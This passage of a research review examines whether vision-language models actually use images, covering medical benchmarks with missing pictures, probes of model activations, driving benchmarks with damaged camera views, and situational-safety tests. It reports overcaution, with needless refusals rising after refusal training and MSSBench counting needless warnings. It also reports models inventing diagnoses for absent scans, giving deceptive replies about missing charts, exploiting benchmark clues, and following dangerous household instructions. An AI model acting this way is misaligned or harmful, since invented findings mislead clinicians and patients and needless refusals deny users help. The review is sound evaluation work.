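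| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 39.9 points from images on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA. Both gains are larger than its scores without images, which contradicts the claim about every combination. The figures may come from a separate run, but at best the claim depends on how the test is run.

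The cleaning method, B-Clean, removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the picture, then tests the models on the remaining questions with the pictures. The removal left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and deletes any remaining questions it can answer.

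B-Clean also removes good questions that a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time, so a benchmark with no clues in the text would lose about half its questions. The two five-option tests lost 74% and 77%, so luck can't explain all of the losses.

As with SABRE, choosing questions that models got wrong makes the scores too low to estimate visual ability. A model that repeated its answers from the test without pictures would score zero, which is how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. Even among these models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two benchmarks where their final scores differed by about five and ten questions.

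### Clues, memory and habit

A model may tend to answer as though a picture were present even when there is none. When it answers correctly, as it often does, this may be because the wording or the options reveal the answer, or because it memorised the question during training.

The best evidence that the wording of questions contains clues to their answers comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a private set of test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models it was compared with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the test questions were private and the base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA. The questions must contain patterns that carry over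 from the training set to the test set. However, the experiment doesn't establish that general-purpose models use those patterns, since they weren't trained on these questions in the same way.

A clue in a question's text can also be legitimate medical information. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from questions based on cases in two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions answerable from the text. A patient's age, symptoms and history can support a diagnosis, so it is reasonable for a model to answer such questions without the image, but they are a poor test of vision.

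Gu and colleagues selected 175 five-option NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. They then replaced the four wrong options in each question with answers taken from unrelated questions.

| Model | Picture, original options | No picture, original options | Picture, wrong options replaced | No picture, wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 90.9% | 20.0% |
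| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 92.6% | 17.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 89.1% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 85.1% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 84.0% | 2.3% |

Without images, four of the models scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, but fell to about that level when the familiar wrong options were no longer included. The right answer was still on the list, so a model that simply remembered it should have kept choosing it. The drop suggests that the models used clues in the set of options. It doesn't rule out memory, though, because many of these questions ask only for the diagnosis, and a model may need the original options to recognise the case.

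Other evidence that models remember benchmark questions is also indirect. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when Asadi and colleagues named the benchmark in the prompt. The name could help the model recall particular questions, or only the style of answer that the benchmark favours. Questions written after a model's training data ended would better distinguish between these two explanations.

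Two models named different tissues on a slide that didn't exist, which neither clues nor memory can explain. Models seem to tend to answer even when they have no image. Gu and colleagues found another sign of this when they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". If the models had chosen "Unknown" because the picture was missing, their accuracy without pictures would have fallen. It rose by 5 to 9 points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, roughly as if they had one fewer wrong option to choose from, but fell by 3 points for o3.

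Asadi and colleagues argue that answering as though a picture were present also makes a model more accurate. When they told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse in 23 of 30 subjects. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it acts as though it has a picture. But the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

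Ahmed and colleagues trace the habit to training. The usual loss rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answer A, given a question Q and a picture V. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores pictures:

$$L_{\text{no picture}}-L_{\text{best}}=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The right side is how much the picture reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If the wording of a yes-or-no question gives no clue to the answer and the picture determines it, the reduction is 1 bit. If the wording already makes one answer 90% likely, the reduction is only 0.47 bits, so training still rewards the model for using the picture, but less strongly.

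The usual training examples also always include a suitable picture, so nothing in the loss trains the model to decline when there isn't one. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Further training on ordinary examples raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures from 44.7% to 96.4%. When they added blank pictures with refusals as the correct reply, the rate fell to zero on blank pictures but was still 91.6% on wrong ones. This is direct evidence that, at least for this model, training examples create or remove the habit of answering without a suitable picture.

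### Swapping the picture

A model that scores well without images may still use an image when it has one. A doctor might guess pneumonia from a cough and a fever, then change the diagnosis after seeing an X-ray. To find out whether a model uses an image, researchers have to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions, kept the text and options, and replaced each picture with one that made a wrong option right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original questions to 51.7% after the swap. The researchers interpreted this drop as a sign of shallow links between pictures and answers, but acknowledged that the new pictures may have been harder.

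The same result is strong evidence that GPT-5 used the pictures. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its original answers, and at most 16.7% of those could have been right after the swap. The new pictures must therefore have changed its answers to at least about a third of the questions.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model could also answer from its prior even when it has an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes while processing its input. They mainly studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

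Each answer was labelled by asking the model the same question with and without the picture. An answer counted as mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts. It counted as non-mirage if the model said it couldn't answer when the picture was missing. Cases in which the model answered both times but differently were left out.

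The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times so that a question's topic would not reveal the label. When one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another produced a non-mirage answer, they used the two as a matched pair. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations, similar to the classifiers that Koishigarina and colleagues fitted to CLIP's embeddings.

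Across three benchmarks combined, the probe was right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the reply was right 65% of the time for Ovis and 52% for Qwen. So the activations carry a little information about the label beyond the choice of words.

A probe trained on the difference between activations with and without the picture did far better, at 92% and 77%. But the label depends on comparing replies with and without the picture. If the difference in activations shows that the model declined to answer without the picture, the probe can recover the label without detecting how the model used the picture. The dataset was also small, with 164 matched examples for Ovis.

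The label is the weakest part of the study. If a model guesses without an X-ray that a heart is normal, then gives the same answer after properly examining the X-ray, the second answer still counts as mirage-like. A model that admits an image is missing may also use images poorly when it has them. Two other labelling rules gave much lower probe accuracy, so the result also depends on the rule. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are heuristic and the findings correlational.

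They also propose two causes of mirages. The model may answer from the text alone, or it may form something like a false picture internally. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few clues, and they take this as a sign of false pictures. They present this as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the suspected activations and seeing whether the answers change.

### Invented medical findings

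Some of the mirages in Phantom-0 could cause harm if they reached a patient's record. GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that nobody had sent. Gemini 2.5 Pro described bleeding and fatty deposits in a missing retinal photograph, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a missing brain scan. A false diagnosis might lead to unnecessary tests, while a false normal report might end an investigation the patient needed.

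Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. Overall, disease diagnoses outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers told the model that one image was attached and demanded a final diagnosis, so the results don't measure how often it would diagnose a missing image in ordinary conversations. The test does resemble an upload error in which the software reports an attachment that never reaches the model.

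Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the bias towards disease comes from the training data, because people tend to collect and ask about medical pictures that show something noteworthy. That would make disease a reasonable prior for such a question, but it can't establish whether a particular patient has a disease.

A model's written explanation doesn't reliably show whether its answer is based on the image. Gu and colleagues found cases where models answered correctly but described features that weren't in the picture. Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on NEJM and VQA-RAD for every model except o4-mini. A doctor who checks only whether the explanation sounds medically sensible could approve an answer with no basis in the scan.

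### Newer models and missing pictures

OpenAI has trained some models to admit when a picture is missing, with mixed results. To train GPT-5, the company removed pictures and other necessary information from requests and rewarded the model for saying that it couldn't complete the task. In a test reported in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI asked questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive replies 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the older o3.

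Later versions did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 answered questions about missing charts in roughly 34% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 88.8%. OpenAI found that strict instructions such as "Only output an integer" were partly responsible, because GPT-5.2 followed them instead of declining to answer. With looser instructions, GPT-5.2's rate was 54%, still about 20 points above GPT-5.1's.

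Gu and colleagues also told models to reply with only an option, which may have discouraged refusals. GPT-4o still refused often, which is why it scored only 3.4% without pictures. Refusing was the better behaviour here, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers penalises it.

Some evidence points to a similar weakness in written conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking context in health conversations when information might be missing. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or the other leading systems of late 2026, so it is unclear how often those models report that a picture is missing.

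Open models still had high mirage rates in 2026. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 vision-language models. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models on blank pictures and two kinds of wrong picture, and found rates of 45.0% to 88.2%. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family had lower rates, with 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version and 45.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

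Ordinary software can check whether a request includes a picture before it reaches the model, but checking whether it is the right picture is harder. Miah and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its question, and withheld the answer when the match was poor. This lowered the mirage rate to 7.5%, though the detector correctly classified only 83.5% of cases as related, unrelated or blank.

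Ahmed and colleagues instead trained the models to decline to answer. They paired each question with the correct picture, a blank one, and two wrong ones, one from the same field and one from another. Mirage rates fell to between 2.9% and 18.1% across the ten models. Training on refusals to unanswerable questions about correct pictures had little effect on these rates, so the training apparently needed examples in which the picture itself was wrong.

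The training also made models decline more questions they could have answered. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rate of such refusals rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. One run of InternVL3-8B reached the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of questions that came with the correct picture.

Wrong pictures from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray, remained the most difficult after training. The trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mirage rate of 24.4% on these pictures, compared with 3.5% on pictures from another field and 0.4% on blank pictures.

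## Road scenes in bad conditions and rare situations

Fog, darkness or a dirty lens can obscure much of the picture from a car's camera, though the camera rarely sends no picture at all. Developers want vision-language models in cars because the models can explain driving decisions in words and apply general knowledge to situations missing from their driving data. Both uses assume that the model bases its answers on the road scene. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with a benchmark called DriveBench.

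### Damaged and missing pictures

Xie and colleagues chose 200 moments from nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded by six cameras around the car. They used software to damage each picture in 15 ways. Including the originals, the set has 19,200 images (200 × 6 × 16) but only 200 distinct scenes.

Five of the 15 kinds of damage imitate weather and lighting (brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain). The others are water splashes and obstructions on the lens, a crashed camera, lost frames, distorted colour saturation, two kinds of blur, and three kinds of transmission error. In a separate condition, every picture was black, so the model had only the text of the question.

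The 20,498 questions cover four tasks: perception (such as whether another car is turning), prediction (such as whether that car will cross the path of the car being driven), planning (what the driven car should do next), and behaviour (the driven car's speed and steering). Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4o, nine general open models, and two models trained for driving, DriveLM and Dolphins.

Damaging the pictures made little difference to many of the models. GPT-4o's average score over the 15 kinds of damage was within 1.4 points of its score on clean pictures in all four tasks. People did worse on damaged pictures, and their score on behaviour questions fell from 69.5 to 54.1, although they saw only 15 of the 200 moments. The table gives six of the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

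| | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

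Much of this apparent robustness arises because the models got little from the images even when the view was clear, so fog could not lower their scores much. "Going ahead" is the right answer to about half of the perception questions, and LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer every time. In the clean column, GPT-4o scored only nine points higher than it would have by doing the same.

The wording of the questions also helped some models. The questions identify a car by its camera and its coordinates in the picture, and a car's position is a clue to whether it is turning. When Xie and colleagues marked the car with a red box instead of giving coordinates, Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy on black pictures fell from 56.5% to 50.0%, the score it would get by always answering "going ahead".

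Some models kept answering as before, but Qwen2-VL 72B's score fell to 23.5% on black pictures, probably because it often declined to answer. That is well below what it would have scored by always giving the same answer. Declining was the better behaviour, but it scored lower than answering, as it did on the medical questions with missing images.

### Unbalanced answers and lenient scoring

DriveBench is a corrected version of an older dataset, DriveLM-nuScenes, in which "going ahead" is by far the most common answer to perception questions. The DriveLM model, which had trained on this dataset, got 95.6% of them right with the pictures, compared with 93.3% for people. It still got 90.7% right when Xie and colleagues set all the visual features to zero, so that nothing from the picture reached the language model.

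The model got 90.7% when its visual features were zeroed but 64.9% when the picture was replaced with black pixels, perhaps because the encoder's unfamiliar output for a black picture disturbed the model's habitual answer. The high score without visual features doesn't extend to the behaviour questions, which ask for steering and speed together. About 79% of those answers include going straight, but going straight at any one speed makes up no more than a quarter. On these questions, the model got 58.8% with pictures and 35.9% without visual features.

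For open questions, many driving benchmarks score an answer by how closely its wording matches a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order. If the reference is "The car is going ahead", the wrong answer "The car is turning left" shares three of five words in order and scores 0.6, while the correct answer "It is driving straight on" shares one and scores 0.2. DriveLM's ROUGE-L score was around 0.55, far above the other models', but its advantage disappeared when a language model graded the same answers, because it had mostly learned how the reference answers are phrased.

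Grading by a language model has a different weakness. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare each answer with the reference and a short description of the key objects. For multiple-choice questions, half of the 100 points depended on the choice and the rest on criteria such as the quality of the explanation. A fluent explanation can therefore earn points even if the car it describes was not visible to the model being tested. The grader also gave very similar scores to different answers when it had only the answer and the reference to compare. It distinguished them better when it was also given a detailed marking scheme and facts about the scene.

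### Noticing that a picture is damaged

A driving assistant should indicate when it can't see well. The models in DriveBench seldom did this unprompted, so Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, for example by asking about important objects "in the snowy day". With this wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by 4 to 14 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 points on average. The models also expressed more uncertainty, and sometimes replied that the picture was too poor to determine what the car was doing.

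Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models know about the damage, but a question that mentions snow might make a model cautious whatever the image shows. Their other experiment, in which the models had to name the damage themselves, is better evidence. Qwen2-VL 7B was right for 76.7% of the weather and lighting cases, and the 12 models averaged between 18% and 52% across all kinds of damage. LLaVA-1.5 13B identified blur 79.8% of the time but still answered "going ahead" to every perception question, so recognising that a picture is blurred evidently doesn't make a model more cautious.

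In the proposed remedy, a vision-language model, InternVL2, uses this ability to identify the damage and pick a program trained to repair it. A separate detector then searches the repaired picture for objects. Xie and colleagues tested two detectors on six kinds of damage, using a standard detection score out of 100.

| Detector | Clean | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 30.6 | 35.4 |
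| DETR3D | 43.4 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

These are relative gains of about 16% and 11%, and they recover roughly a quarter of the performance lost to the damage. Nearly all the benefit came from snow, where BEVFormer's score rose from 16.9 to 41.3. Averaged over the other five kinds of damage, BEVFormer gained 0.9 points and DETR3D lost 0.4. Repair made both detectors worse on pictures with reduced colours, because the lost colours can't be restored. The snow was synthetic, and the repair program had trained on the same kind, so the gain in a real snowstorm could be much smaller.

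### Newer tests in bad weather

All the models in DriveBench are now old. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested newer models, but only six, all open and with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, about real photographs taken in rain, fog, snow, darkness and clear daylight. Their overall accuracy ranged from 60.1% to 78.3%.

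All six models scored higher on night scenes than on clear daytime scenes, even though visibility is better in daylight. The smallest model, Moondream, scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear days. Many of the precautions in the questions are appropriate at night but unnecessary in daylight, so a model that habitually recommends caution will score well on night scenes.

Gangisetty and colleagues also added fog, rain or snow to 24 clear scenes and counted how often a model changed its answer. The rates ranged from 13.4% to 39.3%, which they consider too low. But some answers should stay the same, since fog doesn't change whether there is a junction ahead, and the measure also counts changes from right to wrong. Their results on negated questions are easier to interpret. Five of the six models got between 36.6% and 52.2% right, about what guessing would give, and only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly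 better, at 73.4%.

Scores do seem to fall in real bad weather. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 13,000 test questions about adverse-weather recordings from cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light). Existing models did consistently worse in these conditions. This need not contradict DriveBench, because fog can only lower a score if the questions require information that the fog hides. Some of ObsDriveBench's questions are specifically about how much of the scene is observable. Training on normal weather, followed by reinforcement learning on bad weather, improved Yan and colleagues' own model on those questions and on questions about space and risk.

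Most of this research measures how much performance drops. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly studied whether driving models become suitably less confident as image quality gets worse.

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

Rare situations can be hard even in perfect visibility. Trucks and traffic lights are both familiar, but a driving system that obeys traffic lights being carried on a truck may brake on a motorway. *SAVANT* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) calls such scenes semantic anomalies. Its other examples include a stop sign printed on a billboard and a full moon that a car mistook for a traffic light.

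SAVANT is a method for detecting these scenes with an existing vision-language model. It first prompts the model to describe four layers of the scene in separate queries: the street (road shape, surface and markings), infrastructure (signs, signals and barriers), movable objects (vehicles and people), and the environment (weather, light and visibility). In a fifth query, the model receives the picture again with all four descriptions, checks each layer and the relations between layers, and decides whether the scene is anomalous.

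The pictures came from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled all 9,640 pictures, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of the labels. The test set contains 1,020 of the corrected pictures, half normal and half anomalous. The table gives recall and precision for flagging anomalies. Because the test set is evenly split, the false-alarm rate on normal scenes equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

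| Method, using Gemini 2.0 Flash | Queries | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question: is this scene anomalous? | 1 | 62% | 79% | 16% |
| Free description, then the question | 2 | 66% | 85% | 12% |
| One question that names the four layers | 1 | 94% | 71% | 38% |
| SAVANT | 5 | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| SAVANT with automatically tuned prompts | 5 | 90% | 87% | 13% |

Naming the layers in a single question found the most anomalies but more than doubled the false alarms, so it worked partly by making the model more likely to call any scene anomalous. The full method with tuned prompts found more anomalies than the plain question and raised fewer false alarms, so it was better at telling the scenes apart. The method depended on a capable model. With Qwen2.5-VL, the untuned method raised accuracy from the 73% achieved with a free description to 80% for the 72-billion-parameter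 version, but it did not help the three smaller versions.

Fine-tuning worked better for a small model. Brusnicki and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on the other corrected pictures. With a single query, its recall rose from 48.4% to 90.8% and its precision from 55.3% to 96.7%. But the training and test labels came from the same process, which started with Gemini's output, so the model may partly have learned how Gemini and two reviewers label anomalies. Precision would also be far lower on an ordinary road, where anomalies are rare, than on a test set that is half anomalies.

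Training a model for driving can make it perform worse on other data. Dolphins, which was trained mainly on one driving dataset, did poorly on DriveBench's questions about another. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a test for this kind of forgetting, built from 1,000 scenes with elements that rarely appear in descriptions of driving data.

### Consistent answers and the next few seconds

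A driver also needs to anticipate what will happen next. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the German research centre DFKI and TU Delft collected about 2,700 human-written questions on driving videos, each with four possible answers. They first showed models the frame each question was about and asked the question several times, changing the order of the options. Under the stricter score, a model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly every time.

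| Model | Right once | Right every time | Expected if errors are pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.1% | 69.1% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% | 68% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 55.1% | 33.8% | 40% |
| CogVLM 17B | 53.1% | 29.3% | 38% |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

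$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}\ \text{ for one round},\qquad k+\frac{1-k}{4^4}\ \text{ for four rounds}$$

GPT-4o's score of 76.2% implies that k is 68%, so its stricter score should be about the same. It was 66.1%, so guessing explains most of the drop, as Chang and colleagues also conclude. CogVLM scored nine points below its predicted score, which suggests that the order of the options also influenced its answers.

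The models then received five seconds of video, at one frame per second, and answered questions about a moment 1 to 12 seconds later. On the stricter measure, GPT-4o scored 59.1% at one second ahead, 41.1% at four seconds and 31.6% at twelve. LLaVA-Video, which had been trained on video, scored lower than GPT-4o at one second (53.7%) but higher at twelve (43.4%). Evidently, a model that describes the present well won't necessarily predict equally well.

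Some of this decline is unavoidable, since nobody can foresee a cyclist who is still behind a building. Without human scores on the same questions, it is unclear how much better a model could do. Chang and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no human labels. A model describes the real future frames, and a copy of it learns to produce those descriptions from the earlier frames alone, working forward step by step. This raised accuracy from 38.1% to 43.6% at twelve seconds, but only from 60.2% to 60.8% at one second.

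### From perceiving to deciding

Recognising what is on the road helps a driver only if it leads to the right action. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first named AutoDriDM, tests the step from recognition to action with 6,650 questions about pictures from front-facing cameras. Two experienced drivers labelled every question, and a third person settled disagreements.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 72B |
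|---|---|---|---|
| Which object matters most for the decision | 67.5 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| What state that object is in | 73.7 | 74.4 | 68.2 |
| Weather and light | 92.5 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| Special factors, such as roadworks or an accident | 46.4 | 25.6 | 37.6 |
| Best action | 57.0 | 49.5 | 54.7 |
| Whether a proposed action is safe | 51.9 | 55.1 | 38.2 |

The models were weakest on decisions and on special factors, the features that make a situation rare. A model that misses roadworks, for example, has little chance of choosing the right action for them. The leading models did better on decisions in high-risk scenes than they did overall, perhaps because the danger is more obvious there or because a cautious answer is right more often.

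Tang and colleagues also report that whether a model perceived correctly was only weakly correlated with whether it decided correctly, with most correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. They infer that the models don't connect perception and decisions well. A low correlation is weak evidence for this when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. Suppose a model identifies the key object 68% of the time, and chooses the right action in 65% of those cases but 45% of the others. The correlation is only 0.19, even though the model's decisions depend substantially on what it perceives.

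Their test with 60 pairs of similar-looking scenes is more informative. If success on one picture were unrelated to success on the other, a model that is right 50% of the time would get both right in 25% of pairs. Almost all the models got fewer pairs right than this calculation predicts, which would happen if they gave similar scenes the same answer when the right actions differed. With so few pairs, however, the shortfall was statistically significant for only some models.

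Newer models are much closer to people on general questions about driving. In the tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8 on driving scenes, about 7 points below the human score, and Fable 5 scored 75.8. In the November 2026 benchmark *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, the slightly older GPT-5.5 matched people on questions about driving reasoning (94.0 against 93.2) but was far behind on questions about motion (68.9 against 86.7). This suggests that a model can choose the right action in many of the reasoning questions without judging motion accurately.

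### Explaining a scene and steering a car

Unlike the tests above, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four general-purpose models control a real car, a Toyota Corolla, on a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a safety driver on board. The models received camera pictures and set the steering and speed, and the car could keep moving while they worked out the next command.

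GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, at an average speed of about 1.6 kilometres per hour. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45% of the course on its third attempt, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never passed the first corner. Some models misread which side of a row of cones the lane was on, and others acted on outdated images. Two of the four correctly explained their mistakes afterwards but then drove no better. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models write and how they drive.

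Delay matters far more at normal speeds. Gemini 2.0 Flash took 2.6 seconds to answer the plain question in SAVANT's tests, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 36 metres in that time. Many designs therefore give the language model work that is less urgent. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), it typically makes high-level decisions, such as the desired speed or the distance to the car in front, and a conventional controller carries them out. Other designs train one network to produce the driving actions itself. The paper notes that none of these designs has a built-in safety guarantee.

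Models trained to drive also struggle with rare situations. In *BLUE* (2026), a driving model completed 59.0% of rare simulated scenarios, such as animals crossing or a fully blocked road, compared with 55.0% for the model it builds on. A hand-written planner with direct access to the simulator's data completed 95.3%. A program that knows exactly where everything is can therefore complete most of the scenarios, though its designers may also have adapted its rules to them.

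### Errors in a car with other sensors

A vision-language model's mistake on a benchmark would not always cause a crash on the road. If the model misses a pedestrian in fog, a car that also has radar, LiDAR and an emergency brake may still stop. The model's mistakes matter most when only the model could detect the problem. For example, radar can detect a truck carrying traffic lights, but it can't determine that the lights don't apply to anyone.

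Extra sensors help less if they fail at the same time. Suppose a camera system and a second sensor each miss 2% of obstacles in clear weather and 50% in dense fog, and one obstacle in ten appears in fog. Each then misses 6.8% overall. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle 0.46% of the time. But even if the failures are unrelated within each kind of weather, the true figure is

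$$0.9\times0.02^2+0.1\times0.5^2\approx2.5\%,$$

which is more than five times as high, and nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog. To know what a language model adds to such a car, its developers would have to measure how often it is right in the cases where the other sensors fail. An average over all road scenes, like GPT-6 Astra's 80.8, doesn't contain that information.

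## Judging danger and success from a picture

Some systems act directly on a vision-language model's judgment of a picture. They have no backup, whereas in a car, radar or an emergency brake may catch a hazard that the model misses. A household robot may carry out an instruction because the model found no danger in the scene, and a robot in training may repeat a movement because the model scored it as a success.

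### One request in two scenes

Asking how to practise running is harmless on a clean walkway but worrying at the edge of a cliff. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Situational Safety*, built a test called MSSBench from such contrasts. It has 1,960 request-picture pairs, half safe and half unsafe. In 1,200 pairs, a user talks to an assistant that can see the surroundings. In the other 760, a robot receives a household instruction, such as turning on a microwave that may have a knife in it.

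For the chat part, the team had GPT-4o propose an activity that is safe in each of a set of COCO photographs, then a place where the same activity would do harm. For example, swinging a baseball bat is safe on a field but not in a shop. The team searched the web for pictures of the dangerous places, and three researchers checked the cases by hand. Both pictures come with the same request, so a model can't find the answer in the wording, whereas it often could in the medical tests with missing images. A model that always helps gets every safe case right and every unsafe case wrong, for an average of 50%.

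GPT-4o classified the models' replies as safe or unsafe. The table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how often each model missed a danger and how often it refused or warned about a safe request.

| Model | Chat: dangers missed | Chat: needless refusals or warnings | Household: dangers missed | Household: needless refusals or warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 98.3% | 0.9% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
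| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.7% | 3.5% | 93.4% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.5% | 5.2% | 86.6% | 1.6% |

All of these models tended to do what the user asked, even when the scene made it dangerous. Claude caught the most dangers but gave a few more needless warnings, and it still missed more than half of the dangers in chat. The results are worse in the household setting, where a robot that follows a dangerous instruction can cause harm directly.

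Later benchmarks vary the design. *MCBench* (2026) adds sound and speech to the picture, so the danger may depend on all three. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) keeps the scene the same and changes the user's intention during a conversation.

### Failing to see and failing to connect

A model may miss a danger because it doesn't recognise a knife in a microwave, or because it recognises the knife but doesn't connect it with the instruction. Zhou and colleagues separated these failures by doing part of the work for the models.

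The researchers first asked the models whether the request, or the intention behind it, was safe in the scene. Every model improved, GPT-4o most of all, so part of the problem was that the models didn't assess safety unless asked. The researchers then added a handwritten caption stating the decisive fact, such as "A knife is in the microwave." In chat, this helped the commercial models little, which suggests that they had mostly recognised what was in the picture. It helped the open models more. Those models also improved in chat when given captions they had written themselves, so they could describe a hazard in a picture but fail to account for it when judging safety.

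For household tasks, the team split the work between two copies of a model. The first copy named the thing to check, such as the contents of the microwave, and the second looked at the picture and judged the instruction. The team then replaced the first copy's output with correct information.

| What the second copy received | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The first copy's idea of what to check | 62.1% | 69.0% |
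| The right thing to check | 76.3% | 82.2% |
| What is actually there | 83.6% | 87.1% |

GPT-4o made errors in 31% of cases. Telling it what to check removed 13 points, and telling it what was there removed another 5. In the remaining 13%, it misjudged the danger even when told the decisive fact. Failure to recognise the object therefore accounts for the smallest share of errors, and Claude's figures follow the same pattern. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) presents MSSBench as evidence that visual understanding is a key bottleneck. That is true if visual understanding includes knowing where to look. The breakdown of errors is rough, because telling the model a fact also hints that the fact matters, which can improve its judgement as well.

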